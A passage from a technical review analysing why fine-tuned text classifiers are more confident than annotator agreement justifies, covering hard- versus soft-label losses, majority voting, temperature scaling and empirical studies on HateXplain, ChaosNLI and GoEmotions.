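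Measures that average over many items before comparing them with the model are affected much less. In a bin of 500 predictions, the random errors in individual votes mostly cancel, even with one vote per item. Mimori and colleagues give a correction for the noise that remains in the squared calibration error, and it works with single labels. Annotator-label ECE can also use one vote per item if the annotator is chosen at random from the group. A dataset like HateXplain, with three annotators per post, can therefore support a reasonable estimate of average overconfidence, but it provides much less information about how well a model matches the annotator distribution of any particular post.

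## Mathematical analysis of why the training target produces overconfidence

### The loss on one disputed item

Suppose 70% of annotators give an item label A and 30% give it label B, and let $p$ be the probability a model gives to A. If the training target is the hard label A, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$. Its slope, $-1/p$, is always negative, so any increase in the model's confidence in A lowers the loss. The loss reaches zero only at $p = 1$, and the 30% of annotators who chose B have no effect on it.

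If the target is the annotator distribution, the loss is

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

and its slope is $(p-0.7)/(p(1-p))$. This is negative below 0.70 and positive above it, so the loss is lowest when the model's confidence equals the annotators' share.

| Confidence in A | Hard-label loss | Soft-label loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.935 |
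| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

Moving from 0.70 to 0.95 cuts the hard-label loss by 86% and raises the soft-label loss by about half.

The same holds for any number of labels, because the soft-label loss is the sum of annotation entropy and the KL divergence from the annotator distribution $h$ to the prediction:

$$-\sum_k h_k \log p_k = H(h) + \text{KL}(h\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy, 0.611 in this example, does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. At a confidence of 0.95, the divergence adds the remaining 0.324.

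The slope of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - t_k$, the prediction minus the target. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002 to the three labels of an item on which people split 62/25/13. With a hard label, the slopes are −0.009, 0.007 and 0.002, so the next training step still slightly widens the gap between the top logit and the others. With the annotator distribution as the target, the slopes are 0.371, −0.243 and −0.128, so the step narrows the gap. On the 70/30 item, the soft-label slopes are zero when the two logits are 0.85 apart, while the hard-label slopes are not zero at any finite gap.

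### Majority votes and single random labels

A real model cannot fit a separate probability to every item, because it uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose it must assign the same probability $p$ of label A to 1,000 items, each with a true split of 70/30. The average loss is then lowest when $p$ equals the proportion of those items whose training label is A. That proportion depends on how the dataset's creators produced the labels.

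If one randomly chosen annotator labels each item, about 700 items get A and 300 get B, and the probability of A that minimizes the expected loss is 0.70. The expected loss on a random label $Y$ is $\mathbb{E}[-\log p_Y] = -\sum_k h_k\log p_k$, which is the soft-label loss. A model can therefore learn the annotator distribution from hard labels, even though each label records only one annotator's choice.

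If the label is instead the majority vote of five annotators, A wins on 84% of the items, so the best probability rises to 0.84. The table shows how often A wins for different numbers of annotators.

| True share for A | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
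| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A model that learned these values would be well calibrated when predicting the outcome of the vote but overconfident when predicting one annotator's answer.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) proves that training on majority votes produces overconfidence in logistic regression with two labels. In the paper's basic model, each item has a score $s$ that is a linear function of its features, and $m$ annotators label it independently, each choosing A with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. As the number of items grows, a classifier fitted to all the individual labels recovers the true scores, even with one label per item. A classifier fitted to majority votes still ranks the items correctly, but it multiplies every score by a factor that grows in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$.

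The square root comes from items near an even split. The vote changes from a coin flip to a near certainty over a range of scores whose width shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$ as annotators are added, so the slope of the fitted curve must grow as $\sqrt{m}$. For normally distributed features and many annotators, the multiplier is about $0.91\sqrt{m}$. With nine annotators, it would raise the 70/30 item's score from 0.85 to 2.3 and its probability to 0.91, close to the 0.90 in the table.

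Majority voting also has an advantage in this analysis. When annotators differ in reliability, or the assumed curve is wrong, a fit to all the labels eventually stops getting better at ranking items as annotators are added, while a fit to majority votes keeps improving. Its scores remain inflated, however, so majority voting can improve classifications while making probabilities worse. Someone who knew $m$ and the shape of the curve could try to correct the inflation, but Cheng and colleagues show that majority votes contain less and less information about the correct scale as $m$ grows, so the corrected estimate becomes less precise.

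They tested the predictions on BlueBirds, which has 108 photographs of two similar species with 39 labels each, and CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each. On both, logistic regression on features from a pre-trained network had lower calibration and classification error when fitted to all the labels than when fitted to majority votes. The CIFAR-10H result, however, comes from 441 images on which annotators agreed at most 90% of the time. On the full dataset, where more than 80% of images had unanimous labels, the two methods differed little, as expected when there are few minority votes to discard.

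### When the model memorises its labels

The argument for single random labels fails if the model can fit every training item separately. It can then assign a probability near 1 to A on the 700 items labelled A and near 1 to B on the other 300, which brings the training loss close to zero, well below the 0.611 it would reach by predicting 70/30 on every item. With soft labels, a model that memorises a 70/30 target still predicts 0.70 for A.

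Memorisation could even make training on single random labels produce more overconfidence than training on majority votes. If a classifier copied the label of the most similar training item with full confidence, then on a new item that annotators split 70/30 between A and B, it would answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. A randomly chosen annotator would agree with it 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), so it would be overconfident by 42 points. If the training labels were majority votes of a large group, it would answer A nearly every time and be overconfident by about 30 points.

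Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that a linear classifier's confidence on memorised items approaches 1 as training continues if the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every training item correctly. Moving the weights in the direction of that setting lowers the loss on every item, so the slope of the loss is not zero at any finite setting. Gradient descent with a small enough step drives the slope towards zero, so the weights, and the scores of all training items, must grow without limit.

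The scores grow only as the logarithm of the number of training steps, but confidence rises quickly. On the items closest to the decision boundary, training for ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the score, which cuts the probability of the other label roughly tenfold, for example from 1% to 0.1%. On new items that the classifier gets wrong, the same growth increases confidence in the wrong answers, so the validation loss can rise while the training loss keeps falling.

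Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not apply to separable data. They add that aggregation makes separability more likely, because it removes the conflicting labels that prevent a perfect fit. Their analysis covers a simple model that must average over many similar items, so majority voting inflates its scores by a definite amount. The other paper covers a flexible model that fits every label, and its scores grow for as long as training continues.

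Fine-tuning a language model probably falls between these regimes. The model has enough parameters to memorise a few thousand labels, but training is short, and developers often add weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step and keeps them finite. Kohli used weight decay and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. The hard-label model then needed a temperature of only about 1.05 to fit held-out majority labels. Ordinary precautions can therefore stop the loss function from driving scores up without limit. They do not change the target, however, so a model can still be overconfident relative to annotators.

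### Most inference training data has no votes to aggregate

Majority voting, often blamed for overconfidence, is an incomplete explanation for the two standard inference datasets. About 93% of SNLI's 550,152 training pairs have only one label, so no vote was taken on them. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) reports five labels each for 56,951 pairs in the whole corpus. These include all 20,000 development and test pairs, which leaves about 37,000 training pairs with several labels.

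Each of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs has a single label. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected extra labels only for development and test items. Majority voting therefore cannot explain why a model trained on MNLI is overconfident. In SNLI, it could affect at most 7% of training pairs. Across MNLI and SNLI together, 96% of training pairs have one label.

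Those single labels come from the workers who wrote the sentences. Workers saw a premise and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The label records which kind of sentence the worker was trying to write, so it existed before anyone read the finished pair. If the labels were instead random readers' judgements, a model that did not memorise them should approach the annotator distribution.

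A model trained on labels that record what the writer was asked to produce estimates the writer's assignment, which can be much more predictable than readers' reactions. Suppose writers asked for a definitely true sentence produced 95% of the sentences of a certain type, but only 70% of readers accept such sentences as following from the premise. The loss is lowest when the model gives entailment a probability of 0.95 for these sentences, even without memorisation or majority voting over labels. If writers tend to use particular words for contradictions, the model can also learn those cues.

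During validation, individual annotators' labels matched the writer's label 85.8% of the time in SNLI and 85.2% in MNLI. A model that always predicted the writer's label with full confidence would be roughly 14 to 15 points more confident than the annotators' agreement justifies. This gap is an average over ordinary items and would be larger on disputed ones.

Majority voting is a plausible cause where several people labelled each training item, as in HateXplain. For inference models, memorisation and the gap between writers and readers are more plausible causes. The mathematics shows that each could produce overconfidence, but not how much each contributes to it in a particular classifier.

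### Why temperature scaling on majority labels chooses too low a temperature

The choice of target also matters when developers try to correct a trained model's confidence. Temperature scaling fits a single number, the temperature, and Tao and colleagues analyse what happens when developers fit it to majority labels. Their Proposition 1 considers a group of disputed items that all have the same majority label, chosen by a fraction $q$ of annotators. They assume that the model's confidence in that label is above $q$ on every item. Under these conditions, fitting to majority labels gives a lower temperature than fitting to the annotator distribution.

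The proof compares the two losses on the disputed group. Lowering the temperature raises confidence in the majority label, so the majority-label loss keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero. The soft-label loss is lowest when confidence is near $q$, which requires a higher temperature. For example, if a model has 0.90 confidence on an item where annotators split 70/30, its logits are 2.20 apart, and a temperature of 2.6 lowers its confidence to 0.70.

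When temperature is fitted to majority labels across the whole calibration set, only items on which the majority label does not have the highest logit can keep it from falling to zero. Every other item has a lower loss at a lower temperature. This includes unambiguous items that the model gets right, although Tao and colleagues say that unambiguous items push the temperature up.

The proposition also holds under a weaker assumption. For any item with majority label $y$ and logits $z$, the difference between its two losses at temperature $T$ is

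$$L_{\text{soft}}(T) - L_{\text{hard}}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_k h_k\,(z_y - z_k)$$

The sum is the average gap between the logit of the majority label and the logit of a randomly drawn annotator's label. If this gap is positive on average over the calibration set, the difference shrinks as $T$ rises, which moves the minimum of the soft-label loss to a higher temperature. This condition only requires the model to score majority labels above minority ones on average, which any reasonably accurate classifier should do. The model need not be overconfident on every disputed item or predict every majority label correctly.

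The fitted temperatures are consistent with this. Tao and colleagues obtained temperatures of 3.81 with majority labels and 5.28 with annotator distributions for the language model DeBERTa-v3 on ChaosNLI. The values for an image classifier on CIFAR-10H were 2.03 and 3.18. They report that annotator distributions gave the higher temperature in all their settings, including skin-lesion images with simulated annotators.

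The artificial three-cluster dataset, with its 70/30 split on the middle cluster, shows the bias most clearly. Tao and colleagues also tried two other corrections on it.

| Correction fitted to majority labels | Majority-label ECE | Annotator-label ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25% | 6.26% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.11% | 9.64% |
| Platt scaling | 0.68% | 9.70% |
| Histogram binning | 1.32% | 9.65% |

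Platt scaling fits a weight and an offset for each class, and histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin. All three methods improved the score against majority labels and worsened it against annotators. If the clusters are equally large, the final values are similar because each method brought the network close to being completely certain and right about every majority label. Measured against annotators, a network that fully reached that point would have no error on the outer clusters and an error of 30 points on the middle one, or 10% overall.

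The fitted temperature of 0.62 multiplies every logit by 1.6. In a two-way choice, this would raise a confidence of 0.90 on a middle-cluster point to 0.97, so its excess over the annotators' 70% would grow from 20 to 27 points. The temperature came out below 1 because the network was underconfident about majority labels. The example shows that fitting to majority labels can make overconfidence worse. The real classifiers in the paper were overconfident about majority labels, so their fitted temperatures were all above 1. Scaling reduced their annotator-label ECE in every setting but left much of the error in place.

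### Does the error grow with annotation entropy?

In Proposition 2, Tao and colleagues explain formally why the gap between confidence and the annotators' share should grow with annotation entropy. They assume that confidence is roughly independent of entropy and that the majority label's share falls as entropy rises. They conclude that the expected absolute gap for a model calibrated to majority labels never falls as entropy rises.

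The absolute error grows with annotator disagreement only once the share of annotators choosing the majority label is below the model's confidence. If confidence is always 0.90, the error is 10 points on a unanimous item, zero on a 90/10 item and 20 points on a 70/30 item, so it falls before it rises. The signed gap, confidence minus share, increases throughout, from −10 to 0 to +20. The absolute error also grows with disagreement if the model is almost certain about everything.

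The assumption about shares holds exactly for two labels but only approximately for three. For example, a 62/25/13 split has higher entropy than a 50/50 split (0.91 versus 0.69 nats), even though its majority share is 12 points larger. Such exceptions should matter little in an average over many items.

Tao and colleagues checked the prediction by measuring the average absolute gap after temperature scaling on majority labels. For two image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, the gap rose from about 2% on nearly unanimous images to about 18% on the most disputed ones. For DeBERTa-v3 on ChaosNLI, the gap stayed between 19% and 25% and was largest at the highest entropies.

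The ChaosNLI result is weaker support than it looks. Over the range of entropies tested, the majority share falls from roughly 0.9 to little more than 0.5, yet the error changes by only six points. The model may have been less confident on disputed items, or the gap may have changed sign, which its absolute value doesn't show. A model with confidence near 0.75 everywhere would be underconfident by about 20 points on the clearest items and overconfident by about as much on the most disputed ones. A plot of signed gaps would distinguish these cases.

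The CIFAR-10H figures also suggest that the networks were somewhat less confident about the disputed images. At the entropy of the most disputed group, the most popular label can have at most about 75% of the votes on average. If confidence had stayed near 97%, its approximate level on the clearest images, the error would have been at least 22 points instead of 18.

Kohli provides more direct evidence from a language model. The entropy of the hard-label model's predictions had a correlation of 0.487 with annotation entropy on ChaosNLI, so the model was, on average, less certain about items that divided people. The independence assumption also requires similar accuracy at every level of disagreement, but Nie and colleagues found that models were almost perfect on high-agreement items and close to guessing on low-agreement ones.

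Lower confidence on disputed items slows the growth of the error and can cancel it. Tao and colleagues argue that it would make the error grow even faster, but they appear to have the sign reversed. When the annotators' share falls from 1.0 to 0.6, a model whose confidence stays at 0.95 ends up 35 points overconfident. If its confidence drops to 0.75, the excess is 15 points, and if it drops to 0.60, there is no excess.

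Independence is therefore false for at least some models, but the conclusion about the signed gap requires only that confidence falls more slowly than the annotators' share as entropy rises. Training on majority votes makes this likely over much of the range. In the table of voting outcomes, as the share for A drops from 0.90 to 0.70, the chance that A wins a vote of nine drops only from 0.999 to 0.90. Closer to an even split, A's chance of winning falls faster than its share. A model that had learned the chances for five annotators exactly would be overconfident by 9 points at a share of 0.90, 14 points at 0.70, 8 points at 0.60 and zero at 0.50, so its error would peak at moderate disagreement.

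Kohli's results show that KL divergence from the annotators' votes continues to rise with annotation entropy in an actual hard-label model. When test items were divided into three groups by annotation entropy, the average divergence was 0.158 in the lowest group, 0.222 in the middle one and 0.299 in the highest. KL divergence covers the whole distribution, so these figures do not isolate confidence in the top answer. The slope also depends on the model's overall confidence. In a model that Kohli trained with heavy label smoothing, which lowers confidence on every item, the divergence fell as annotation entropy rose.

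## Observational studies of finished classifiers

Training on majority votes should make a classifier more confident than its annotators' agreement justifies, but the size of this effect in practice can't be worked out from the mathematics alone. Observational studies take trained classifiers and compare their confidence with the annotators' votes on each test item. Few publish average confidence separately for agreed and disputed items, which would be the most useful figures, so readers have to infer overconfidence from errors, correlations and rankings.

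### Hateful or merely offensive

Muhumuza and colleagues trained three versions of BERT on HateXplain, which has three votes per post. They trained each version for three passes over the training data, using the same learning rate for all three.

- The hard-label model learned from majority labels.
- The soft-label model learned from vote shares.
- The multi-head model had one BERT network with 106 output layers, or heads, one for each annotator with at least 50 training posts. Each head learned from one annotator's labels. To classify a new post, the researchers averaged the probabilities from all 106 heads.

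Annotators disagreed on 950 test posts. On 405 of these, the study's boundary cases, votes split only between hateful and offensive.

| | Hard-label | Soft-label | Multi-head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.826 |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 0.579 | 0.577 | 0.545 |
| Accuracy on boundary cases | 0.595 | 0.605 | 0.553 |
| Average confidence on boundary errors | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

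The hard-label and soft-label models have the same overall accuracy, 0.691, but their confidence on boundary errors differs by six points. Likewise, Bisharat and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy on cyberbullying comments differed greatly in how well they matched the annotator distribution.

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that majority voting makes a contested judgement look like fact and that "models inherit that false certainty". They argue that the problem must be fixed in annotation, for example with a graded scale of harm, because neither soft labels nor separate heads raised accuracy on boundary cases.

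The accuracy figures only weakly support that argument, because even an ideal classifier would do worse on disputed posts than on agreed ones. Suppose 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. When three random annotators split two to one on such a post, the majority label is "hateful" 60% of the time. When all three agree, it is "hateful" 77% of the time. A classifier that always chose the more popular label would score 60% on the disputed posts and 77% on the agreed ones. If many HateXplain posts are this evenly balanced, 58% may be close to the best score any training method could achieve on disputed posts.

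All three models were more accurate, by a similar small margin, on disputed posts at the boundary between hateful and offensive than on other disputed posts. The hard-label model was right on 59.5% of the boundary cases and about 57% of the others. Most disputed posts, 545 of 950, had at least one vote for "normal".

The multi-head model's lower accuracy comes from disputed posts with the majority label "offensive". It classified 24.5% of these correctly, compared with 45.4% for the hard-label model. On disputed posts with the majority label "normal", the published figures imply that it was right about 71% of the time, compared with about 57% for the hard-label model. Averaging the heads seems to have moved its answers away from "offensive", the middle category, rather than making it worse at disputed posts in general.

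Muhumuza and colleagues report a test set size of 1,892, but their counts by majority label (594 hateful, 548 offensive and 782 normal) add up to 1,924. Only the larger total is consistent with the three overall accuracies, so 1,892 is probably a mistake. The results above don't depend on that figure.

### Confidence on errors

The study reports confidence only for boundary cases that a model got wrong. On these posts two annotators chose the majority label and one chose the other harmful label, so at most one annotator in three gave the model's wrong answer. Compared with that share, the hard-label model was overconfident by at least 38 percentage points, the soft-label model by at least 31 and the multi-head model by at least 16. By this standard the multi-head model's confidence of 0.495 is high, although Muhumuza and colleagues describe the model as appropriately uncertain.

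However, no classifier could look underconfident in this comparison. With three labels, the highest probability is always at least one third, and a classifier that correctly rules out "normal" has a confidence of at least 0.5. Looking only at errors also selects posts where the votes happened to go against the model. In the 60/40 example, a model that correctly assigns 0.60 to "hateful" counts as wrong whenever two of the three annotators choose "offensive". Only one third of the votes on those posts match the model's label, so it appears overconfident by 27 percentage points.

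A better test would use all 405 boundary cases. Two thirds of the annotators agree with the model when it is right and at most one third when it is wrong, so average agreement is at most 0.53 for the hard-label model, 0.54 for the soft-label model and 0.52 for the multi-head model. Confidence on correct answers is missing, but classifiers are usually at least as confident when they are right. If confidence were the same on right and wrong answers, the hard-label model would be overconfident by about 18 points and the soft-label model by about 11. The multi-head model's confidence would be about 2 points below its upper limit of 0.52 for average agreement.

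This calculation supports the claim that the hard-label model was overconfident on boundary cases. It does not show that the model was overconfident overall, because these posts were selected for disagreement. The model's confidence on posts where annotators agreed would help to settle this, but the study does not report it.

Averaging also partly explains the multi-head model's low confidence. Suppose 64 heads give "hateful" a probability of 0.95 and the other 42 give "offensive" 0.95. The average for "hateful" is 0.59, even though every head is nearly certain. Averaging cannot raise confidence above the heads' average confidence, and it lowers confidence whenever they prefer different labels. If the heads differ because their annotators have different thresholds, the lower confidence is informative. But some heads had only about 50 training posts, so random differences between them could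 also lower confidence. The heads' individual confidence would show how much of the drop comes from averaging.

The three averages also cover different posts because the models made different errors, about 164 for the hard-label model, 160 for the soft-label model and 181 for the multi-head model. The study reports one result per model, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

### Highlighted words as evidence against carelessness

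High confidence would be easier to defend if the dissenting votes were mistakes. To test whether they were, Muhumuza and colleagues compared the words that HateXplain annotators highlighted as reasons for their labels. For each pair of annotators, they divided the number of words both highlighted by the number at least one highlighted.

Among pairs of annotators who gave a boundary case different labels, 73.1% had an overlap of at least 0.3 in the words they highlighted, and 58.2% had an overlap of at least 0.5. Their average overlap was 0.586, compared with 0.568 for pairs who chose the same label, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels.

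If dissenters had often misread the posts, they would probably have highlighted different words from the other annotators. The overlap is therefore good evidence that most annotators reacted to the same part of the text. It is weaker evidence that they chose the label carefully, because an annotator who was in a hurry or misunderstood the definition of "hateful" would also highlight an obvious slur.

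### Annotator disagreement, confidence and learning difficulty

In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) fine-tuned 29 pre-trained models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ChaosNLI. They used 24 BERT models of different sizes and five language models with about a billion parameters each, including Llama 3.2 and Pythia. They repeated the work on DynaSent, a sentiment dataset with five annotators per sentence.

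For each test item, the study compared how much the annotators disagreed, how uncertain the models were, and how hard the item was for the models to learn. Measures of difficulty included the share of models that got the item wrong and the average probability that the models assigned to the majority label during training. The table shows how some of these measures correlate with annotation entropy, using Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the items.

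| | Average model entropy | Share of models wrong | Low probability on majority label during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT models | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| SNLI, billion-parameter models | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| MNLI, BERT models | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| MNLI, billion-parameter models | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| DynaSent, BERT models | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| DynaSent, billion-parameter models | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

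Model entropy is at best a modest guide to which items people dispute. The probability the model gives the majority label during training is a better guide in every row, but calculating it requires the majority label, so it can't identify disputed items among new, unlabelled texts.

Mickus and colleagues describe the relationships between these measures as neither linear nor monotonic, meaning that one measure does not consistently rise or fall as another rises. A straight-line fit between an annotator measure and a model measure never explained more than 20% of the variation. Noise around a straight line could produce the same result, so the poor fit alone does not show that the relationships are curved.

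Comparing the models' uncertainty with their failures gives stronger evidence. For the billion-parameter models on SNLI, the correlation between average entropy and the share of models that were wrong was 0.88 among items that most models got right and −0.56 among items that most got wrong. The models were therefore most uncertain on items that divided them, and more confident on items that nearly all of them got wrong.

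Disagreement between models follows a curve like this mostly by definition, because models that all predict the same wrong label do not disagree. Average entropy could stay high if every model predicted that label with low confidence, so its fall shows that individual models were more confident on these shared errors.

This pattern helps to explain the weak link with annotator disagreement. In random pairs of one SNLI item that most of the BERT models got wrong and one that most got right, annotators disagreed more about the first 72% of the time. For the billion-parameter models, the figure is 67% on SNLI, and on MNLI the figures are 58% and 61%. Some disputed items therefore leave the models uncertain, while on others most of the models confidently choose a label that most annotators rejected. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports the same problem in eight fine-tuned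 vision models, and uses the term "human-only disagreement" for images on which the models agree and people do not. A rule that sends low-confidence cases to a person would miss these images.

The low correlations probably understate what a well-trained classifier can do. Mickus and colleagues did not tune each model, and they expect more accurate models to match people better. They trained their MNLI models with a learning rate of 0.000001, which is low for fine-tuning, so some may have learned too little. ChaosNLI contains few items with unanimous votes, and this narrower range of disagreement lowers correlations. On DynaSent, five votes per sentence give a noisy estimate of annotation entropy, which also lowers correlations. Kohli's hard-label model reached a correlation of 0.487 on ChaosNLI.

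### Finding ambiguous texts from model uncertainty

If a model's uncertainty reflected annotator disagreement, developers could use it to find ambiguous texts without paying for extra annotators. Alies, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2025), in *Measuring Label Ambiguity in Subjective Tasks using Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether it does on GoEmotions comments, Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and posts from the social network Gab. They reduced GoEmotions to nine emotions and 23,990 comments, with an average of 2.8 annotators each. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and the similar model XLNet for 14 passes over the data, repeating each run with three random seeds.

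After ordinary training on majority labels, the entropy correlation was only 0.084 on GoEmotions, 0.081 on the film reviews and 0.036 on the Gab posts. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained models raised it to 0.218, 0.212 and 0.073. With soft labels, it reached 0.375, 0.290 and 0.375.

The small number of annotators limits how high these correlations can be, but it cannot explain why the majority-label models did so badly. The soft-label models were tested against the same noisy votes and reached a correlation of 0.375 on GoEmotions, more than four times the majority-label result. The texts therefore contain information about which items people dispute, but the majority-label models' probabilities reflect little of it.

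Alies and colleagues compared the pairs of emotions that annotators most often assigned to the same comment with the pairs that the GoEmotions classifier most often confused. Half of the ten most frequent pairs appear in both lists, including neutral and approval, and annoyance and disapproval. The classifier often confuses the same emotions that people do, but its confidence is little help in identifying the comments on which annotators disagree.

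The GoEmotions results also show that reducing overconfidence is different from identifying disputed items. Label smoothing, which mixes every hard label with a small uniform distribution, cut the mean KL divergence from the annotators' votes from 5.3 to 1.1, while the five-model average cut it to 3.3. But label smoothing raised the entropy correlation less than the five-model average did, to 0.155, because it moves every training target away from certainty by the same amount, whether or not annotators disagreed.

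Alies and colleagues also tested whether model entropy could identify ambiguous items. They flagged the 40% of items with the highest entropy and checked the flags against the annotations, counting nearly every item on which annotators disagreed as ambiguous. Averaged over the three datasets, the error rate was 43.6% for majority-label models, 41.2% for the five-model average and 37.4% for soft-label models. Random flagging had an error rate of 51.4%, and calling every item unambiguous would have given 47.5%. A developer who used a majority-label model to choose texts for extra annotation would do only slightly better than choosing at random.

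A different classifier trained on the same source of comments did much better. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, report an entropy correlation of 0.471 for a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on all 28 GoEmotions categories. Its predictions were also furthest from the annotators' votes on the comments where they disagreed most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.10 on comments with full agreement and about 0.37 on the rest.

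Part of the difference between 0.084 and 0.471 may come from the choice of test items. Inoshita and colleagues selected 2,000 comments so that annotators fully agreed on a quarter of them, and no two annotators shared a label on another quarter. In the full dataset, these groups make up 13.6% and 6.3%. Including more items from both extremes tends to raise a correlation. They also drew the comments from the full corpus and do not mention excluding those in the model's training data. If the test set included some of those, the model may have learned their labels directly.

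### Morality and toxicity

Classifiers trained on majority labels are sometimes less certain than human annotators. Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, studied Reddit posts and tweets labelled for moral concerns such as care and fairness, as well as arguments labelled for human values. They trained five RoBERTa models on majority votes for each dataset and averaged their predictions. Measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, the averaged predictions were more certain than the annotators on the Reddit posts (a difference of 0.109) and tweets (0.076), but less certain on the arguments (0.144).

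Two features of the design bias these results towards underconfidence. Averaging five models lowers confidence, and having only three to five annotations per item makes people look more certain than they are. A single RoBERTa model compared with a larger group of annotators would probably look more overconfident on all three datasets.

The entropy correlation also varied widely, from 0.155 on the arguments to 0.291 on the Reddit posts and 0.505 on the tweets. Falk and Lapesa looked for text features that predict uncertainty. On the arguments, longer texts tended to divide annotators more, but models trained on majority votes were more certain about them. Length may therefore be one source of misplaced confidence, but only a small one, because text features explained only about 3% of the variation in annotator disagreement on that dataset.

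The most favourable results come from comments labelled for toxicity. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) used the Civil Comments dataset, which records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. Each model's score is the chance that it is less certain about a randomly chosen heavily disputed comment than about a randomly chosen other one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 435 comments, a fine-tuned HateBERT scored 0.70. Google's Perspective scored 0.75, and two versions of Detoxify scored 0.65 and 0.77.

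Some of these scores are probably too high, because HateBERT, Perspective and the better version of Detoxify were trained on Civil Comments, including the test comments. The other version of Detoxify was trained on Wikipedia comments instead, so its score of 0.65 is a better guide to performance on new text. Yadav also trained a logistic regression on word counts, using majority labels, and its confidence scored 0.70 on comments left out of its training. A classifier trained on majority labels can therefore still learn which comments are disputed. It probably helps that such a simple model cannot easily memorise individual comments.

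Like entropy correlation, these scores don't show whether a model's overall level of confidence is right.

Direct comparisons of confidence on agreed and disputed items are easier to find for generative models that state their own confidence. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), which examines the scoring of educational assessments, Claude Haiku's stated confidence averaged 0.909 when human scorers agreed and 0.833 when they did not, while Gemini Lite's averaged 0.994 and 0.980. Gemini Lite's drop was too small to be much use to someone reading its scores. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and the spread of five people's politeness ratings was no stronger than 0.14 for any of the six models.

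### What observation cannot show about causes

Finished classifiers usually differ in several ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which part of training caused their overconfidence. The two GoEmotions studies used different training sets, test samples and numbers of categories, and they calculated correlation differently. Any of these could have contributed to the difference between their correlations of 0.084 and 0.471. Alies and colleagues trained for 14 passes over the data, which may also have encouraged memorisation, but they did not compare shorter and longer training.

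The HateXplain study comes closer to an experiment, because its hard-label and soft-label models differ mainly in their training targets. Soft labels probably explain some of the six-point difference in confidence on boundary errors, although each model was trained only once. The multi-head model differs in its labels, its output layers and how its predictions were combined, so the study cannot show which difference lowered its confidence. None of the three models was trained on one randomly chosen vote per post, which would help to separate the effect of majority voting from that of using hard labels.

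Mickus and colleagues compared classifiers that shared a pre-trained model or a subset of the training data. Sharing either had little effect on whether two classifiers gave an item the same label. The comparison did not cover how confident the classifiers were. To find what makes fine-tuned classifiers overconfident, researchers need to train models that differ in only one factor at a time.

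## Controlled experiments on what makes fine-tuning produce overconfidence

Some experiments change one part of fine-tuning, such as the number of training steps or the mix of examples, and measure the effect on calibration. Nearly all score confidence against a single label per item, so they can show what makes a model overconfident in general but only suggest why it is overconfident on low-agreement items. Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, come closest to a test on disputed items. They limited the influence of the training examples that were hardest to fit, and then removed those examples.

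### Training time and model size

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa and T5 on sentiment, inference and topic classification. They varied six factors, including the number of training steps, the number of examples and the size of the model, and found two phases. In the first, accuracy and confidence both rise, and ECE goes up or down depending on which rises faster. In the second, accuracy levels off but confidence keeps rising, so ECE increases.

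Confidence in wrong answers rose through both phases. After ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, T5 was 86.5% accurate, with an average confidence of 94.9%. Its confidence averaged 96.5% on correct answers and 84.1% on wrong ones.

Larger models followed the same pattern. Earlier research had found them better calibrated, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to the use of difficult tests, on which accuracy was still improving with model size. Where accuracy had levelled off, as on a dataset of Yahoo questions, increasing model size mainly raised confidence, and ECE was higher.

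Average confidence on errors can be misleading, because the set of errors changes during training. Suppose a model makes one error with confidence 0.5 and another with confidence 0.9. If further training corrects only the first, average confidence on errors rises from 0.7 to 0.9, although the model's confidence on the remaining error hasn't changed. The gap between average confidence and accuracy over all inputs doesn't have this problem, and it also grew in the second phase.

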